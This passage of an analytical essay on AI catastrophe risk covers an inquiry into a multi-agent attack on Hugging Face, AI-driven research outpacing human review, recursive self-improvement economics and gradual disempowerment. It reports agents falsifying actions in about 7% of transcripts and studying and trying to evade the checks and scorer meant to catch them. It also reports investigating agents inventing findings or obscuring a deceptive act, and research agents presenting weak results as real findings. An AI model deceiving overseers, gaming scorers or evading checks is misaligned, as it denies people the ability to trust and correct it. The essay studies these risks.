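The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from the company. These agents looked for patterns and picked out passages for the investigators to read. The investigators also traced messages to the agents that had written and read them, and talked to nine OpenAI researchers. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators chose 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity.

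This was enough to reconstruct the main events, how the agents divided the work and the reasons they gave for joining in. But some mistakes lasted a long time. The investigators thought that "PHASEONE", a term that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage of a joint project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. One of the investigators' AI agents left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. The reports these AI agents wrote ran to well over a thousand pages and were often hard to understand.

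GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident it was analyzing, accounting for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. Using two checkers that share a model raises the same problem, but here the model was also under investigation.

The investigators don't know why a large group of agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They found falsified actions in about 7% of the transcripts. All of these were small and obvious tests, but a better falsification might have left no trace. The investigators could not run new experiments on the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down. The inquiry's scope did not include how the model's training led to this behaviour. METR has called for investigations that cover such causes, and The Decoder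 reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

The inquiry supports the weak claim that people can't keep up with AI agents in the time available, but not the strong claim that people couldn't understand them even with unlimited time. The agents wrote in words, and Wijk and colleagues believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' mistakes. If future agents exchanged lists of internal numbers instead, people couldn't understand them even with unlimited reading time.

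### AI research without human reviewers

A second route to catastrophe starts with AI systems doing most AI research. They would have to improve AI so quickly that people stopped reviewing the work properly, and a serious flaw would have to go unnoticed in a model powerful enough to do great harm. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that the risk of losing control might increase if AI systems could fully build their own successors.

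The first step is well under way by Anthropic's own measure. The company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, meaning that people supervised that work only at a high level. The figure had been 1% five months earlier, according to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's models made the ratings, so they may have overrated work like their own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also points out that a larger role for AI doesn't prove that each generation speeds up the next.

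Independent evidence is less impressive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for AI models and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers.

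The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed ideas close to those of the original researchers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults that people later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents left more than half of their credit for AI models unspent.

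Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues got similar results when they repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, and they plan to try newer models. For now, agents seem much better at research that a computer can score, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments, than at deciding what would count as a good answer.

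These graders could judge the work in detail because they had spent months on the same questions. Even they found the papers dense and unclear, and most reviewers of AI-written research would know far less about the subject.

### Does faster research keep getting faster?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or computing power. Suppose training methods become 1% more efficient. This affects the rate of further improvements directly, by a per cent, and also makes AI systems c per cent more capable. If each 1% of extra capability raises the rate of improvements by b per cent, acceleration sustains itself when

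a + b × c > 1

Suppose a is 0.4, b is 0.2 and c is 2. Then a + bc is 0.8, so each gain leads to a proportionally smaller one and progress eventually stops speeding up. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and b rises to 0.35, a + bc is 1.1 and progress keeps speeding up.

Cunningham and colleagues then make a rough estimate for real systems, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI speeds up engineers suggest that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, research would become 2.4 times as productive at 9% per point, compared with four times at 15%.

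The threshold rises as good ideas get harder to find. Research may also run short of data, computing power for experiments, or people to do the parts that AI does badly. But Cunningham and colleagues say the 9% has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and lengthy acceleration.

Chan and colleagues are more worried. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They argue that automation could add the equivalent of millions of people to the thousands who now work on the most advanced AI, because a company can run many copies of a system at once. Years of progress could then take months or less, which they call an intelligence explosion, and people might have little or no oversight of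 the research.

Not everyone expects this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that some observers see AI's role in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Chan and colleagues recognise that limited hardware, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns could prevent an intelligence explosion, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

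People could lose track of AI research even if its growth rate stays constant. Suppose reviewers can check all of the research today, but output grows by 50% a year and review capacity by only 20%. After five years, output would be 7.6 times as large and review capacity 2.5 times as large, so reviewers could check only about a third of the work.

Human review also slows progress, which gives companies a reason to cut it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic. Suppose a project takes four days to write and one day to review. Skipping the review saves 20% of the time. If AI cuts the writing to 0.4 days, the project takes 1.4 days, and skipping the review saves 71%. So the temptation to skip review grows at the same time as the amount of unfamiliar code.

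Companies could resist it by requiring human approval for the most important changes, such as those to how they train and test models. They could also test each new model with methods that earlier models did not help design, so that a flaw is less likely to pass unnoticed from one model to the next. Chan and colleagues propose that governments limit how fast capabilities grow and monitor high-stakes experiments, with the option of shutting them down.

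### Handing over decisions one at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could lead to catastrophe without a sudden leap in its abilities or any system that seeks power. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people's work. A government funded by taxes on wages loses money if its workers are ill or on strike. If most of its income came from taxes on AI companies, it would have less reason to listen to workers.

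Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, which suggests that this outcome isn't inevitable. But it was a democracy before it found the oil, and its economy still needs workers.

Competition could start the process. Suppose human oversight costs a firm 5% of its sales, while rivals that have dropped it make a profit of 4% of sales. If the firm's prices and other costs match theirs, it loses 1% of sales and can't stay in business for long. Its managers might understand the danger of giving up oversight and still feel forced to do it.

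Much of this could therefore happen even if everyone understood the AI. Workers who know exactly how a machine replaced them can still have lost the power to strike. Opacity mainly makes the change harder to notice and undo. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to do work that is too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely. They think markets could eventually become so complex that nobody could make informed decisions about them or regulate them effectively.

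| Step | Evidence so far | What people could do |
|---|---|---|
| Firms and governments drop oversight to compete | At He and colleagues' company, the share of code changes with any human review fell from 89% to 68% | Make every competitor meet the same standard |
| Institutions need people's work less | Pay for labour has stayed at about 60% of American output for over a century | Spread the ownership of AI, or tax and redistribute its profits |
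| People can't follow decisions or make them without AI | Reviewers already struggle with volume, but there is little direct evidence of lost skills | Keep staff who regularly do the work themselves |
| Losses in the economy, politics and culture reinforce one another | Mostly argument and historical comparison | Protect voting, courts and the press from AI companies' wealth |

The last step could turn a series of separate losses into a catastrophe. Companies that grew rich by replacing people could use the money to influence voters and laws, which would make it easier to replace more people. In the most extreme version, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy until many people could no longer afford necessities.

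Kulveit and colleagues expect people to have trouble stopping this even if they notice it. Growth could be fast, and most people could be getting richer while their share of decisions shrank. This is plausible, but a gradual change would give voters years to react, and people have often restricted powerful industries. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, says they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled, people might keep enough of the work to remain indispensable.

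A loss of understanding could also leave people unable, in practice, to reverse a decision to rely on AI. Suppose a city lets AI decide benefits claims for ten years, and the staff who knew the rules retire. The council could vote to switch the system off, but nobody would be able to process claims the next morning. The city could check whether it was becoming this dependent by running the office without AI for a week each year.

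No single company or AI system would be responsible for a change like this, so testing models one at a time wouldn't prevent it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work would have to come later, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

### Can people control what they don't understand?

People already control many things they don't understand. Doctors long prescribed aspirin without knowing how it worked, and a government minister can't follow most of what her department does. These examples show that opaque systems aren't always dangerous, but the comparison works best for things that behave consistently and whose failures people can see and correct. OpenAI's agents, unlike aspirin in a safety trial, studied the checks they expected and tried to get around them.

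Another objection is that a capable AI isn't necessarily powerful. A model that could plan a bank robbery can't move money without access to the bank's systems. This is a strong argument for limiting access, and it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that much of people's work will be controlling AI. The July incident partly supports the objection. During the period Wijk and colleagues studied, the agents never found a general way to trick the scorer, and they could do little more to Hugging Face once it had cut them off.

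However, the agents achieved things together that Wijk and colleagues think none of them could have done alone. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks. A limit that holds against one agent may therefore not hold against hundreds. People also tend to give a capable system more access because that makes it more useful. Each extra permission may look reasonable, but someone has to keep track of what the permissions allow in combination.

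The remaining objection is that people can slow deployment. Cunningham and colleagues agree that politics and regulation could substantially delay the use of AI, even after it can do AI research as well as people. A delay would help most against gradual disempowerment because it would give institutions time to adapt, but it is harder to arrange when companies are racing. According to The Next Web, Anthropic argues that a pause by one company alone would only change who leads, and wants a system that would let several companies and countries slow down together and check that the others had done so.

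Slower deployment also does not prevent harm from systems that have not been deployed. About 95% of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. To prevent such incidents, a government would first have to know what companies run internally and then set limits on it. That is why Chan and colleagues want auditors inside AI companies and regular reports on how much of the research AI is doing.
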